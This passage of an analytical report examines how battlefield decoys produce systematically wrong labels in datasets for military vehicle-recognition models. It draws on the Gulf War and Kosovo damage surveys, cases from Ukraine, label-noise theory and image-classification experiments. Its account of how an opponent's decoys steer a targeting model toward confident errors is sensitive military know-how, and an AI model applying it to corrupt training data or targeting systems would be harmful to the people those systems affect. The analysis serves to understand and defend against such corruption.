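The fact that none of the roughly 100 claims was confirmed does not establish an error rate of 100 per cent, because the survey did not determine which objects were decoys and which were lorries, and some launchers may have been damaged and driven away. But a dataset of "mobile launchers, destroyed" compiled from the 1991 claims might have contained no launchers at all. Opponents have most reason to make good decoys of targets that are few, valuable and well hidden, such as mobile launchers. Labels corrupted by decoys would therefore be concentrated in those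 classes, with few among lorries and cars.

### Ukraine, where nobody can yet inspect

Corley's team of 200 people needed nine weeks to work through 1,955 reports. Ukraine's defence ministry says its DELTA system now records more than three times as many hits in a single day. No army could inspect them all, and while the front holds, most of the targets are on ground that the side claiming the hits does not control.

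The evidence instead consists of individual cases. In January 2026, a claimed kill of a Ukrainian F-16 fighter turned out to be of a mock-up. Decoys have also become an ordinary commercial product. The Czech firm Inflatech sells inflatable replicas of tanks and rocket launchers that imitate the shape, heat and radar reflection of the originals. In Kosovo-style checks, a thermal image could serve as the second source for a visual report. If a decoy imitates both the look and the heat of a real vehicle, agreement between the two sources is much weaker evidence than it was in 1999.

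Soldiers have also put out mannequins to deceive drones that find people by computer vision. It is unknown whether the drones attack the mannequins more often than they would attack an empty trench, or whether footage of such attacks is later labeled "infantry" in a training set.

These cases cannot be used to calculate how often decoys were wrongly confirmed as real targets, because outsiders learn that a strike hit a decoy only when the decoy's owner announces it or the attacker's own video is clear enough to show it. An unrecognised decoy stays in the attacker's records as a destroyed fighter or launcher, and its owner usually benefits from not correcting the error.

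## Theory: why deceived labels are not random noise

Ground surveys try to count wrong labels, but what a model learns also depends on where the errors fall. If two datasets each have 8 per cent of their labels wrong, a model trained on one may classify every object correctly while a model trained on the other takes every decoy for a real launcher. Computer scientists have studied this effect since the 1980s, mostly with careless annotators, faulty equipment or hostile users in mind, and their results apply to decoys with some adjustment.

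### Four models of label error

Suppose that every object in a dataset is either a real launcher or a decoy, and that analysts label each one "real" or "decoy". Write x for an object's appearance, meaning everything the picture records about it. Among objects with appearance x, a share p(x) are real. Analysts label a real one "decoy" with probability a(x), and they label a decoy "real" with probability b(x), which is the confirmation rate for decoys of that appearance. The share that ends up with the label "real" is then

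q(x) = (1 − a(x)) · p(x) + b(x) · (1 − p(x)).

The first term covers real objects that kept their label, and the second covers decoys that received the wrong one. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) derive this formula in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* and build most of their analysis on it. A model trained on the labels can learn only q, but its users want p. The standard models of label error differ in what they assume about a and b.

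| Model of error | Assumption | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | a(x) and b(x) are the same constant everywhere | An annotator's hand slips on the menu |
| Class-dependent | a and b are constants but may differ from each other | Analysts reject 2% of real launchers and accept 30% of decoys, whatever the picture shows |
| Instance-dependent | a(x) and b(x) vary with appearance | Analysts make more mistakes on blurred pictures |
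| Malicious | With probability β, an adversary substitutes any picture with any label | An intruder rewrites part of the dataset |

Random label noise covers the uniform and class-dependent models. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) uses a table, T(i, j), for the probability that an object of class i receives label j. Under uniform noise at rate τ with c classes, each wrong label has probability τ/(c − 1). The survey cites reported error rates of 8.0 to 38.5 per cent in real-world datasets. At 8 per cent with ten classes, each wrong label has a probability of just under 1 per cent. Under instance-dependent noise, the probability also depends on the image, x. Most of the training methods surveyed assume that errors do not depend on the image, because that dependence is hard to model.

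The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced the malicious model in 1985. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li give its adversary unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the truth and of the learning program's current state. They call the uniform model "benign" by comparison, because it corrupts only the labels and leaves the pictures ordinary.

### Where deceived labels fit

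Deceived labels are instance-dependent: the probability of a wrong label, b(x), is high only for objects that look like certain makes of decoy. The errors also run in one direction, because a decoy leads analysts to accept something false and at first gives them no reason to reject a real launcher. Analysts who have been fooled repeatedly could start rejecting real launchers, which would help the opponent just as much. Simulated damage likewise leads analysts to label intact objects "destroyed", not the reverse.

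Ordinary instance-dependent errors are more common when the image is poor or the object is ambiguous. Menon and colleagues think it reasonable to expect human annotators to make more errors on intrinsically harder items. A decoy can cause an error on a sharp image that the analyst found easy to label, so neither the image quality nor her confidence indicates that the label may be wrong.

The opponent chooses which class to imitate, how many decoys to set out and where to put them. This resembles the malicious model, but the opponent is weaker than Kearns and Li's adversary in most respects. He cannot write a label himself and has to deceive an honest person through a sensor, and he usually knows nothing about the training program. But he can raise the share of decoys by making more of them, whereas the malicious model fixes the error rate β in advance.

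*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares malicious noise, where chance decides which examples the adversary may corrupt, with "nasty" noise, where the adversary sees the whole dataset and picks them. Decoys are closer to malicious noise, since they add false examples to the honest ones. Simulated damage is closer to nasty noise, since the opponent picks which surviving launchers to disguise. Blanc and colleagues proved that the two kinds are equally hard for a learning program that has to work on any mixture of objects. They also proved, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that if the mixture is fixed and known, there are problems where efficient programs tolerate less nasty noise than malicious noise by an arbitrarily large factor. Nobody has shown that recognising vehicles is such a problem.

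Researchers who model several annotators usually sort them by motive. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (Dawson and Polikar, 2021) distinguishes good-faith labellers, who make natural errors, from bad-faith ones, who work out the correct label and deliberately enter the most likely wrong one. Its method uses the record of who labelled what to filter out the bad-faith labels. A deceived label comes from a good-faith labeller, but an opponent chose the error. Filtering by labeller would not help much, because a good decoy fools most honest analysts and the errors are spread among them.

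### Ten thousand objects

Suppose analysts label 9,000 real launchers and 1,000 decoys. The decoys differ from the launchers in some consistent way that is visible in the images, such as the proportions of the cab, but analysts in a hurry do not know what the difference means. They label all the real launchers correctly and 800 of the decoys as real, so 8 per cent of the 10,000 labels are wrong. For comparison, suppose other analysts always recognise the decoys but make slips when labelling, at the same rate of 8 per cent for launchers and decoys.

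| | Labelled "real" | Labelled "decoy" |
|---|---|---|
| **Deceived analysts:** 9,000 real launchers | 9,000 | 0 |
| **Deceived analysts:** 1,000 decoys | 800 | 200 |
| **Random slips:** 9,000 real launchers | 8,280 | 720 |
| **Random slips:** 1,000 decoys | 80 | 920 |

Both datasets contain 800 wrong labels. A simple model trained on each one learns the most common label for each appearance. In the dataset with deceived labels, 800 of the 1,000 objects with the odd cab are labelled real, so the model classifies every decoy as real. The analysts were wrong about 80 per cent of the decoys, and the model is wrong about all of them. In the dataset with random slips, the most common label for both appearances is correct, so the model makes no errors.

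More data sharpens the contrast. Suppose the training set contains only a few decoys, each labelled independently. The table gives the probability that most are labelled "real", in which case the model learns the wrong answer.

| Decoys in the training set | Model wrong, deceived labels | Model wrong, random slips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 8% |
| 5 | 94% | 0.5% |
| 25 | 99.96% | about 1 in 90 million |

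Collecting more pictures helps when labeling errors are random. But if analysts of the same skill label more pictures of the same decoys, the model only becomes more confident in the wrong label. With a single decoy in the dataset, it has at least a one-in-five chance of learning the correct one.

The model learns the analysts' mistake when they confirm more than half of the decoys that it cannot tell apart. Had they accepted 400 of the 1,000 decoys, the model would have learned from the other 600 labels and classified all the decoys correctly. The average confirmation rate over all decoys is not enough to predict the result, however. Suppose that it is 40 per cent, made up of 500 crude decoys that fool analysts 10 per cent of the time and 500 good ones that fool them 70 per cent of the time. A coarse model that cannot tell the two makes apart gets them all right. A finer model that can tell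 them apart gets the good ones wrong, so its error on decoys is 50 per cent. A better sensor or a larger network can therefore make the result worse while the labels stay the same.

### What a correction can recover

The deceived dataset still contains some information about which launchers are real. Analysts labelled 100 per cent of the real launchers "real" but only 80 per cent of the decoys, so a model that learned those shares, instead of just the most common label, could use the difference to help distinguish launchers from decoys.

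*Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, shows how to do this for class-dependent errors with known rates. One method changes the probability above which the model classifies an object as real. This threshold should be one half for a model trained on correct labels, and (1 − a + b)/2 for one trained on noisy labels with error rates a and b. In the example a is 0 and b is 0.8, so the threshold is 0.9. The share labelled real is 0.8 for decoys and 1.0 for launchers, so the model separates them perfectly.

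Their other method changes the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. In the example, a "real" label keeps its ordinary penalty, while a "decoy" label counts as five ordinary "decoy" labels minus four ordinary "real" ones. For the 1,000 decoys, the 200 correct labels then add 200 × 5 = 1,000 votes for "decoy" and subtract 200 × 4 = 800 votes for "real", which cancels the 800 wrong labels. The total is the same as perfect labels would have given. On an artificial dataset, Natarajan and colleagues kept accuracy above 88 per cent with 40 per cent of the labels corrupted.

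An even cruder remedy in this example is to count each "decoy" label more than four times, so that the 200 outweigh the 800. Developers often give extra weight to rare classes anyway, so some would fix the problem without noticing it. Other common practices would make it worse. Blanc and colleagues define a class of learning programs that ignore contradictory examples, so that adding the same picture once as "real" and once as "decoy" leaves the result unchanged. Such a program would treat 800 "real" labels against 200 "decoy" labels exactly as it would treat 600 against none, which removes the only sign in the dataset that something is wrong.

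All of this depends on the errors being class-dependent, which they are only because every non-launcher in the example is a decoy. Suppose the dataset also contains 9,000 lorries, which nobody mistakes for launchers, and that lorries and decoys share the label "not a launcher". Analysts have now mislabelled 800 of 10,000 non-launchers, an average rate of 8 per cent. The corrected threshold is (1 + 0.08)/2 = 0.54. The share of decoys labelled as launchers is 0.8, well above that threshold, so the model again classifies every decoy as real. The correction fails because it uses the average rate, when the actual rate is zero for lorries and 80 per cent for decoys. Giving the rarer class extra weight no longer helps either, because the lorries make the two classes nearly equal in size.

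Menon and colleagues proved a guarantee for labelling errors that vary with an object's appearance. It requires that, for objects that look the same, analysts are equally likely to err in either direction, and that the probability of error is always below one half. The best decision rule for the noisy labels is then also the best for the true ones, and a learning program that gets close to the best result on the noisy labels also gets close on the true ones. Its shortfall on the true labels can be larger than on the noisy ones by a factor of up to 1/(1 − 2r), where r is the highest error rate. This factor is about 1.2 when r is 8 per cent and 5 when r is 40 per cent. Deceived labels break both conditions, because the errors go in one direction and the error rate on decoys is 80 per cent.

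### Why the labels alone cannot settle it

It is fairly clear that even a cleverer method could not succeed without the two conditions. Analysts labelled 800 of the 1,000 objects with the odd cab as real. The objects may all be decoys, with a confirmation rate of 80 per cent, or they may all be real launchers of an unfamiliar model, 200 of which the analysts wrongly rejected. The pictures and labels would be the same in both cases, so no program could get both right.

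Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, proved that this kind of ambiguity limits what a classifier can learn from noisy labels. If the two error rates, for rejecting real objects and for accepting decoys, add up to at most ρ, any method that uses only noisy labels will in the worst case have an error rate at least ρ/16 higher than that of the best possible classifier, however large the dataset. For ρ = 0.8 that is five percentage points. The proof uses two possible worlds that differ in one ambiguous type of object. In round numbers, for ρ = 0.8, five-sixths of these objects are real in one world, and analysts reject 40 per cent of the real ones. In the other world one-sixth are real, and analysts accept 40 per cent of the decoys. Analysts label exactly half of these objects "real" in both worlds, so the learner can only guess which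 world it is in.

The theorem describes the worst case, and a particular dataset may do less harm. Im and Grigas also give an upper limit on the harm from ordinary training, which is 3ρ when one counts plain errors. At ρ = 0.8 that limit is 2.4, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Their theory is therefore useful for low error rates but gives a developer little help in predicting how badly a strongly deceived dataset will turn out. The lower limit is more useful. They conclude that learning needs either some clean samples or strong assumptions about the errors. For decoys, a clean sample is a set of objects whose identity someone has established by means other than the same picture.

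Kearns and Li's limit for malicious errors rests on the same kind of argument. For almost any learning task, a program that must keep its error below ε both on real objects and on the others can tolerate a rate of malicious errors, β, only if β is smaller than ε/(1 + ε). This holds even with unlimited data and computing time. At β = 8 per cent, no program can guarantee an error below 0.08/0.92, or about 8.7 per cent.

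Their proof can be restated in terms of vehicles. Two rare types, U and W, appear alongside a common launcher. In one world U is a launcher and W is a decoy, and in the other the roles are reversed. In each world, the rare type that is a launcher makes up 8.7 per cent of all launchers. An adversary who controls 8 per cent of the examples labelled "real" fills them with whichever type is the decoy. In both worlds, the examples labelled "real" are then 84 per cent common launchers, 8 per cent U and 8 per cent W. The adversary does the same to the examples labelled "decoy", so a learner cannot tell from either set which rare type was planted.

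No learning method can guarantee an error rate below 8.7 per cent, but the deceived model in the example does much worse and gets every decoy wrong. Part of the reason is that Kearns and Li let the learner draw real objects and decoys from separate supplies, each corrupted at the same rate. In the example the errors all fall on the scarce class, so an overall rate of 8 per cent means that 80 per cent of the decoys are mislabelled. Blanc and colleagues note that a program with unlimited computing time can get within a constant factor of the 8.7 per cent limit by searching for the rule that agrees with the most labels.

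No such floor exists for uniform errors. Many efficient learning programs can reach any accuracy as long as the error rate stays below one half. But Kearns and Li found that if a program sees only positive examples, the tolerable rate of uniform errors falls to the same ε/(1 + ε), at least when the program knows only an upper limit on that rate. A dataset with thousands of pictures labelled "launcher" and none labelled "decoy" is in roughly this position, so even careless slips would do lasting damage to how a program trained on it handles decoys.

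### Decoys that the sensor cannot tell from real objects

In the cases so far, the image contained a difference between the decoy and the real object that the analysts overlooked, but some decoys leave no such difference. The best Iraqi launcher decoys of 1991 probably left none in images from an aircraft's camera at night. Whether a decoy can be distinguished depends on the sensor and has little to do with the analyst's skill. The same decoy might be obvious on radar but look identical to the real object in a photograph.

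If the 1,000 decoys in the example look identical to the 9,000 real launchers, 90 per cent of the objects with that appearance are real. If analysts again label 800 decoys as real and 200 correctly, they must have recognised the 200 from something outside the picture, such as an intercepted message. An analyst with only the picture could not tell decoys from launchers and would probably label all 10,000 objects real.

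No classifier can separate the two groups. The best it can do, even with perfect labels, is to classify everything as real and be wrong 10 per cent of the time. Deceived labels do harm by distorting the probability the model reports. According to the formula, the share labelled real is 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.98, so a well-trained model will report a 98 per cent probability that an object is real when the correct figure is 90 per cent. Its users will expect two decoys in every 100 such objects, when on average there are ten.

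An officer whose rules require 95 per cent certainty before a strike would hold fire with a well-calibrated model and fire with this one. The false confidence also persists after later evidence. Suppose a second, independent source reports something ten times more likely if the object is a decoy than if it is a launcher. A 90 per cent probability that the object is real (odds of 9 to 1) then drops to 47 per cent, but a 98 per cent probability (odds of 49 to 1) drops only to 83 per cent.

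Anyone who knows the confirmation rate, b, can solve the formula for the share of objects that were real. With a = 0, that share is (q − b)/(1 − b), and (0.98 − 0.8)/0.2 gives the correct value of 0.9. The result is sensitive to b, however: assuming a confirmation rate of 70 per cent gives a real share of 93 per cent, and assuming 90 per cent gives 80 per cent. The Kosovo survey could not establish the confirmation rate even roughly.

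Random slips at 8 per cent also distort the probability, but in the other direction. The share of objects labelled real would be 83.6 per cent, and the model would be too cautious. To correct this, a developer needs only the rate of slips, which they can estimate by having the same pictures labelled twice.

### A test set labelled by the same analysts

Developers would normally discover a bad model by testing it. Suppose they test on another 10,000 objects, in the same proportions and with distinguishable decoys, labelled by the same analysts in the same way. The table compares the model that classifies everything as real with a perfect model that recognises every decoy.

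| | Everything "real" | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| Score against deceived labels | 98% | 92% |
| Score against labels with random slips | 83.6% | 92% |
| Score against the truth | 90% | 100% |

Deceived labels favour the worse model, as in the earlier test of Models A and B. The deceived model loses points only on the 200 decoys that the analysts recognised, while the perfect model loses points on the 800 they missed. Random labelling errors lower both scores but leave the better model ahead, and in a large test set the ranking is usually what the developer needs.

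In general, if decoys make up a share d of the test set and the confirmation rate is b, the deceived model leads by d × (2b − 1). The test therefore favors the deceived model when b is above one half, which is also when most of the decoys' training labels are wrong. The lead also shrinks when decoys are rare. With one decoy per thousand objects and b = 0.8, it is 0.06 of a percentage point, and a developer would probably regard the two models as equal.

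New pictures do not help if analysts with the same information label them. Their errors also affect training, because developers use held-out labels to choose settings. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that a developer who does not know the error rates can tune the correction on held-out data. Suppose the deceived analysts labelled those data and the developer tunes for plain accuracy. The corrected threshold of 0.9 then scores 92 per cent and the uncorrected threshold of 0.5 scores 98 per cent, so tuning removes the correction.

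*Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning (2020)* provides some experimental evidence for this effect. It reports on neural networks trained to sort pictures of clothing, with the same kind of errors added to the training and validation labels but not to the test set. With 35 per cent uniform errors, accuracy was 58 per cent on the corrupted validation labels and 89 per cent on the clean test set. When the errors instead fell on items that resembled another class, the figures were 83 and 76 per cent. The second network therefore looked much better on the validation labels, although it was actually worse. This differs slightly from the choice between two models in the example, because the networks were trained on different errors, and no opponent chose those errors.

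### Where the example stops holding

The example assumes that a decoy's appearance either identifies it with certainty or does not distinguish it from a launcher at all. Most decoys probably lie in between, with some appearances belonging mostly to launchers and others mostly to decoys. At a confirmation rate of 80 per cent, this does not change the model's decisions, because even an appearance that belongs only to decoys is labelled "real" most of the time. At 40 per cent, however, the formula gives a majority of "real" labels to any appearance that is real in more than one-sixth of cases, when the correct threshold is one half. A confirmation rate below one half therefore protects the model only from decoys that it can identify with near certainty.

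Partial differences also affect how reliably the model's scores rank objects. With a constant confirmation rate, the share labelled "real" rises with the true share, so the objects most likely to be decoys still rank last. Menon and colleagues proved that the order also survives under a broader model of human error, in which mistakes are most frequent on the hardest items. A distinguishable decoy can violate that assumption. Suppose that half the vehicles under camouflage nets are real, and that cautious analysts reject 20 per cent of the real ones and accept 10 per cent of the decoys. The share labelled "real" is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 45 per cent. The decoys with the odd cab score 80 per cent, although none of them is real. A reviewer who started with the lowest scores would therefore check the netted vehicles before these decoys.

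The example also assumes many independent labels. In a real archive, 1,000 pictures may show only 50 decoys, with one judgement copied to every picture of the same object. The relevant training size in the table is then the number of objects. Copying also weakens the protection against random slips, because one slip copied to twenty pictures can outnumber the correct labels of a rare type. Neural networks can also memorise individual pictures instead of learning the most common label for each appearance. They then reproduce the analysts' 80 per cent error on the training pictures, and their output on new pictures is harder to predict.

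The example also assumes that the dataset has a decoy class, which none of the public programme documents mentions. Without one, analysts who recognise a decoy have nowhere to record it and may leave it out. If they all do, the 200 correct labels are lost, the remaining 9,800 objects are all labelled "real", and neither a new threshold nor extra weight can recover the distinction between decoys and real objects. The pilots' reports from Kosovo had the same gap. The error rate that matters for a training set is the share of recorded decoys that are labelled wrongly, which can be close to 100 per cent even when analysts are good at their work.

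An existing decoy class with correct labels has the opposite effect. If a developer adds pictures of the same make of decoy from a reliable source, a little over 600 of them would outweigh the 800 wrong labels in the example. The opponent can start again by changing the decoy's appearance, because the reliable pictures would then cover only the old make.

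## Training experiments with structured label errors

In the 10,000-object example, a model classified every decoy as a launcher because most of the labels on decoys were wrong. Experimenters can test this reasoning on real neural networks. They take a dataset with trusted labels, change some of the labels by a fixed rule, train a network on the result, and score it on test images with unchanged labels. None of the experiments below used decoys, so how well they apply to labels made wrong by deception depends on how closely the rule resembles what an opponent does.

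### How much random noise a network absorbs

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept every correctly labelled picture and added others with random labels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they added 100 randomly labelled pictures for each correct one, and a four-layer network still classified 91 per cent of the test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes, accuracy stayed above 85 per cent with ten random labels per correct one. On ImageNet, a much larger set, they added five random labels per correct one, and the right class was still among the network's five best guesses more than 70 per cent of the time.

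A network can still learn when each correct label comes with 100 random ones. A random label on a digit is right one time in ten, so of every 101 labels about 11 are correct, while each of the nine wrong digits gets about 10. With enough examples, a network can pick up that difference. Networks learn in small batches of pictures, and within a batch the corrections from random labels roughly cancel, while those from correct labels add up. Noisier labels require more data. To reach 90 per cent accuracy on MNIST, the network needed 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50.

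Rolnick and colleagues then tested unevenly distributed errors. With 20 noisy labels per correct one, they made the wrong labels favour the digits that a network most easily confuses with the right one, the digits it least confuses with it, or digits in an arbitrary order. Accuracy stayed close to the level for uniform errors until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the correct one. Errors that favoured easily confused digits did slightly less harm than errors in arbitrary order. This is encouraging for ordinary datasets, where people mostly confuse things that look alike.

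Successful decoys break the condition that protected these networks. In the experiments, the chance of a wrong label depended only on the picture's class, so if the correct label was the most common one for a class, it was also the most common for every kind of picture in that class. In the version of the example with 9,000 lorries, 92 per cent of the objects that are not launchers are labelled correctly, a far larger lead than 11 to 10. But among pictures of decoys, "launcher" labels outnumber correct ones by four to one. These errors also do not cancel out, because they all push the network towards "launcher".

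In another experiment, Rolnick and colleagues took pictures of things outside CIFAR-10's ten classes, gave them random labels from the ten, and mixed them into the training data. Accuracy fell only about half as far as it did with mislabelled pictures from CIFAR-10. Decoys are like these outside pictures when a dataset has no decoy class, but the result may not apply to them because analysts do not label decoys at random. The test set also contained none of the outside pictures, so the accuracy score does not show which class the network would give them. Rolnick and colleagues wrote that they had assumed label errors came from a random process and not an adversary, and that developers would still need test sets vetted by experts.

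### Errors that depend on the picture

*Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* compared uniform errors with three other kinds. Class-dependent errors swap classes that a trained network tends to confuse. Clustered errors fall on groups of similar pictures. For feature-dependent errors, the experimenters trained one network and used its class probabilities to train a second. If the second network rated a picture as similar to another class, they relabelled it as that class. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures of clothing.

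| Labels wrong | Uniform | Class-dependent | Clustered | Feature-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 91% | 90% | 89% |
| 25% | 90% | 89% | 85% | 80% |
| 45% | 88% | 86% | 70% | 67% |
| 65% | 85% | 47% | 50% | 48% |

Class-dependent errors did little damage up to an error rate of 45 per cent and a great deal at higher rates. Accuracy was still 80 per cent when 55 per cent of the labels were wrong, but it fell to 47 per cent at the next error rate tested, probably because a wrong label had become more common than the correct one in several classes. Rolnick and colleagues found the limit at the same point. Feature-dependent errors had no range in which they did little damage.

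With structured errors, more data stopped helping beyond a tenth of the training pictures. When 35 per cent of labels were wrong, a network trained on a hundredth of the pictures scored 66 per cent, one trained on a tenth scored 77 per cent, and one trained on all of them scored 76 per cent. With uniform errors, the score rose from 70 to 89 per cent over the same range. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic for decoys.

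The experiment also differs from the decoy case in other respects. The relabelled pictures were borderline cases, such as a shirt cut like a coat, and the network partly recovered from the errors. With 45 per cent of its training labels wrong, it still classified about 67 per cent of the test pictures correctly. In the 10,000-object example, the model did worse on decoys than its labels did. Clustered errors may be a better stand-in for a single make of decoy, since similar pictures are mislabelled together. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy fell to 31 per cent when 35 per cent of the labels had clustered errors, compared with 38 per cent for feature-dependent errors and 52 per cent for uniform errors.

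### Simulated annotators

Dawson and Polikar generated label errors by using neural networks to simulate annotators. For MNIST, they used ten small networks, each trained on only 200 digits. For SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they used five networks, each trained on 20,000 pictures. The simulated honest annotators mislabelled about 7.6 per cent of pictures in MNIST and about 9 per cent in SVHN, and a simulated bad-faith annotator entered its second-best guess.

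Dawson and Polikar tested training methods for noisy labels on MNIST. In one test, nine honest annotators gave 1,000 labels each and a single adversary gave up to 49,000. In another, ten annotators gave 5,800 labels each and up to nine of them were adversaries. Three leading methods lost accuracy as the share of bad labels grew. Their own method estimates how each annotator would have labelled everyone else's pictures and combines the estimates. It withstood the single adversary but failed, like the others, when most of the annotators were adversaries.

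That method works because honest annotators tend to make different mistakes. Dawson and Polikar give an example in which seven honest annotators label a picture of a zero. Three get it right and the other four label it 1, 4, 6 and 7, so zero is still the most common answer. If the picture had shown a decoy launcher, the four would probably all have written "launcher" and outvoted the three.

### Labels made from degraded pictures

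Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, created label errors by damaging the images shown to the annotators, without changing the annotators. They added frost, snow, blur, speckle or other damage to CIFAR-10 images and had four image-recognition models of different designs label them. They picked one model's label at random for each image, attached it to the undamaged original, and trained a new network on the resulting dataset. They compared this method with an older benchmark in which imperfect models label undamaged images.

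The table gives accuracy on clean test images for ordinary training and for Co-Teaching. Co-Teaching trains two networks side by side. Each network selects the examples whose labels are easiest to fit and passes them to the other for training, on the assumption that wrong labels are harder to fit than correct ones.

| Where the errors came from | Labels wrong | Ordinary training | Co-Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
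| Imperfect models, clean pictures | 10.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% |
| Light frost | 10.1% | 85.0% | 86.8% |
| Imperfect models, clean pictures | 19.4% | 79.1% | 82.3% |
| Moderate snow | 19.4% | 78.9% | 84.3% |
| Imperfect models, clean pictures | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% |
| Moderate speckle | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% |
| Severe loss of contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% |

At error rates of 10 and 20 per cent, the source of the errors made little difference. Near 50 per cent, Co-Teaching collapsed on labels from damaged pictures but still worked on the older benchmark, although the error rates were almost the same. Islam and colleagues attribute the collapse to "attractor classes". When pictures lose contrast, the labelling models start to label many different animals and objects as cats. The share of pictures labelled "cat" rose by 19 percentage points, and only about a quarter of the pictures with that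 label showed a cat. In the older benchmark, the largest rise for any class was 8 points. Wrong labels concentrated in one class are consistent with one another, so the networks fit them as easily as correct labels, and Co-Teaching keeps them in training.

DivideMix, another method that relies on wrong labels being hard to fit, also did badly at error rates near 50 per cent. It scored below ordinary training at low error rates too, so its poor results are weaker evidence about attractor classes.

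In the 2020 comparison, Co-Teaching was the best of four methods against feature-dependent errors on CIFAR-100, where it scored 55 per cent against 38 per cent for ordinary training. It would have been a poor choice here. The error rate was higher this time, but the older benchmark's result at 47.8 per cent suggests that the rate alone did not cause the poor performance.

Decoys would turn whatever they imitate into an attractor class, much as "tank" was in the pilots' reports from Kosovo. The set-up also resembles an object record in which a judgement made from one poor picture carries over to later, sharper ones.

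To check that the damage had caused the errors, Islam and colleagues repeated some tests using only pictures that all four models had labelled correctly when undamaged. The error rate for severe loss of contrast fell only from 47.3 to 43.7 per cent, and Co-Teaching still failed. But the annotators were models, and a different set might have produced different attractor classes. Islam and colleagues also trained networks only on CIFAR-10, and they warn against using their reference data on human disagreement as a guide to how people would label badly damaged pictures.

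### Errors that people made

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, collected real labelling mistakes by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures. Each picture is 32 pixels square, roughly the length of a ten-metre vehicle in a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels. Three workers labelled each picture. Individual workers were wrong about 18 per cent of the time, and taking the majority vote of the three cut the error rate to 9 per cent.

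The published rates also imply that all three workers agreed on the same wrong answer for about 240 pictures, or 0.48 per cent. At least one worker was wrong on 40.21 per cent of the pictures, so all three were right on 59.79 per cent, but all three agreed on 60.27 per cent. If they had erred independently and spread their errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, there would have been about three such pictures. Agreement among three people is therefore very good evidence for ordinary pictures. The exceptions are pictures that mislead everyone in the same way, as a good decoy is meant to do.

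The workers' errors depended on the picture as well as the class, and were often more common in one direction. Workers mislabelled trucks as automobiles, and deer as horses, more often than the reverse. For CIFAR-100, Wei and colleagues had one worker label each picture, and 40 per cent of the labels were wrong. For streetcars, pine trees and shrews, the most common label was a wrong one. Only about 200 pictures were labelled "streetcar", although 500 show one. So for at least a few classes, honest workers with no opponent trying to deceive them broke the condition on which the networks of Rolnick and colleagues depended.

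Wei and colleagues trained a range of popular methods on the human labels and on artificial errors, found consistent gaps in performance, and concluded that human errors pose difficulties that artificial ones do not. The workers were not trained analysts, and they earned three cents for every ten pictures before bonuses, which paid for only seconds of work on each. Imagery analysts would presumably make fewer such mistakes, though the shared ones might be the hardest to remove through training.

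### Radar pictures of military vehicles

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from radar echoes, by day or night and through cloud. In *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that wrong labels are unavoidable because these images are hard for people to read. They used MSTAR, a public dataset of ten types of military vehicle, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks, several armoured carriers and a lorry. The standard training set has 2,747 images.

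Fu and colleagues tested uniform errors, in which a mislabelled vehicle could get any other name, and look-alike errors, in which it could get only the name of a similar vehicle, so that a T-62 became a T-72. With 20 per cent of labels wrong, an ordinary network scored 86 per cent under uniform errors and 95 per cent under look-alike errors. With 40 per cent wrong, it scored 78 per cent under uniform errors and 77 per cent under look-alike errors. Fu and colleagues' method combines the radar image with measurements of the strongest echoes and separates suspect labels class by class. With 40 per cent of labels wrong, it scored 98 per cent under uniform errors and 91 per cent under look-alike errors.

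This experiment has the most relevant pictures of the group, and it involves look-alikes. But both look-alikes are real vehicles, and the T-62 pictures were mislabelled at random. At the 40 per cent rate most of them were still correctly labelled, whereas most pictures of a convincing decoy would be mislabelled.

Assigning errors picture by picture is also unrealistic. The standard training set contains radar pictures of one physical vehicle of each type, taken from all sides. An analyst who misidentified the T-72 would probably have mislabelled all 232 pictures of it. The realistic error rate for a type in such a dataset is therefore close to either zero or 100 per cent, and the experiment tested neither.

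### What a whole-test score leaves out

Almost every accuracy figure above is an average over a whole test set, which can hide large differences within it. Fu and colleagues also report accuracy by vehicle version. They trained on particular vehicles with 30 per cent uniform label errors and tested on other versions of the BMP-2 infantry vehicle and the T-72. Their method averaged 82 per cent, but accuracy ranged from 89 per cent for one T-72 (510 of 573 pictures) to 66 per cent for one BMP-2 (282 of 429). This spread comes from differences between the vehicles, not from where the wrong labels fell.

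Errors confined to one small group would be even harder to see. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, so if a network got wrong all 50 pictures of some unusual kind of truck that it would otherwise have recognised, its score would fall by half a percentage point, less than the gap between most of the methods that researchers compare. The usual experiments do not create such a group, and among the studies here, only those with clustered errors come close. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026), a study on finding bad labels, still corrupts 10 to 50 per cent of the labels, either uniformly or according to how often a trained network confuses two classes. Under both rules, every picture in a class has the same chance of being mislabelled.

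Digits, clothing, frogs and centred radar images of single vehicles are convenient because anyone can download them and check the true labels. But they also limit these experiments, because they test only whether a network can name an object that someone has already found. A model for satellite or drone imagery must also find the object. An experimenter could test deceived labels more closely with public data by giving most pictures of one vehicle type the name of a similar type, leaving every other label correct, and reporting accuracy on the mislabelled type alone.

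## When a model labels its own training data

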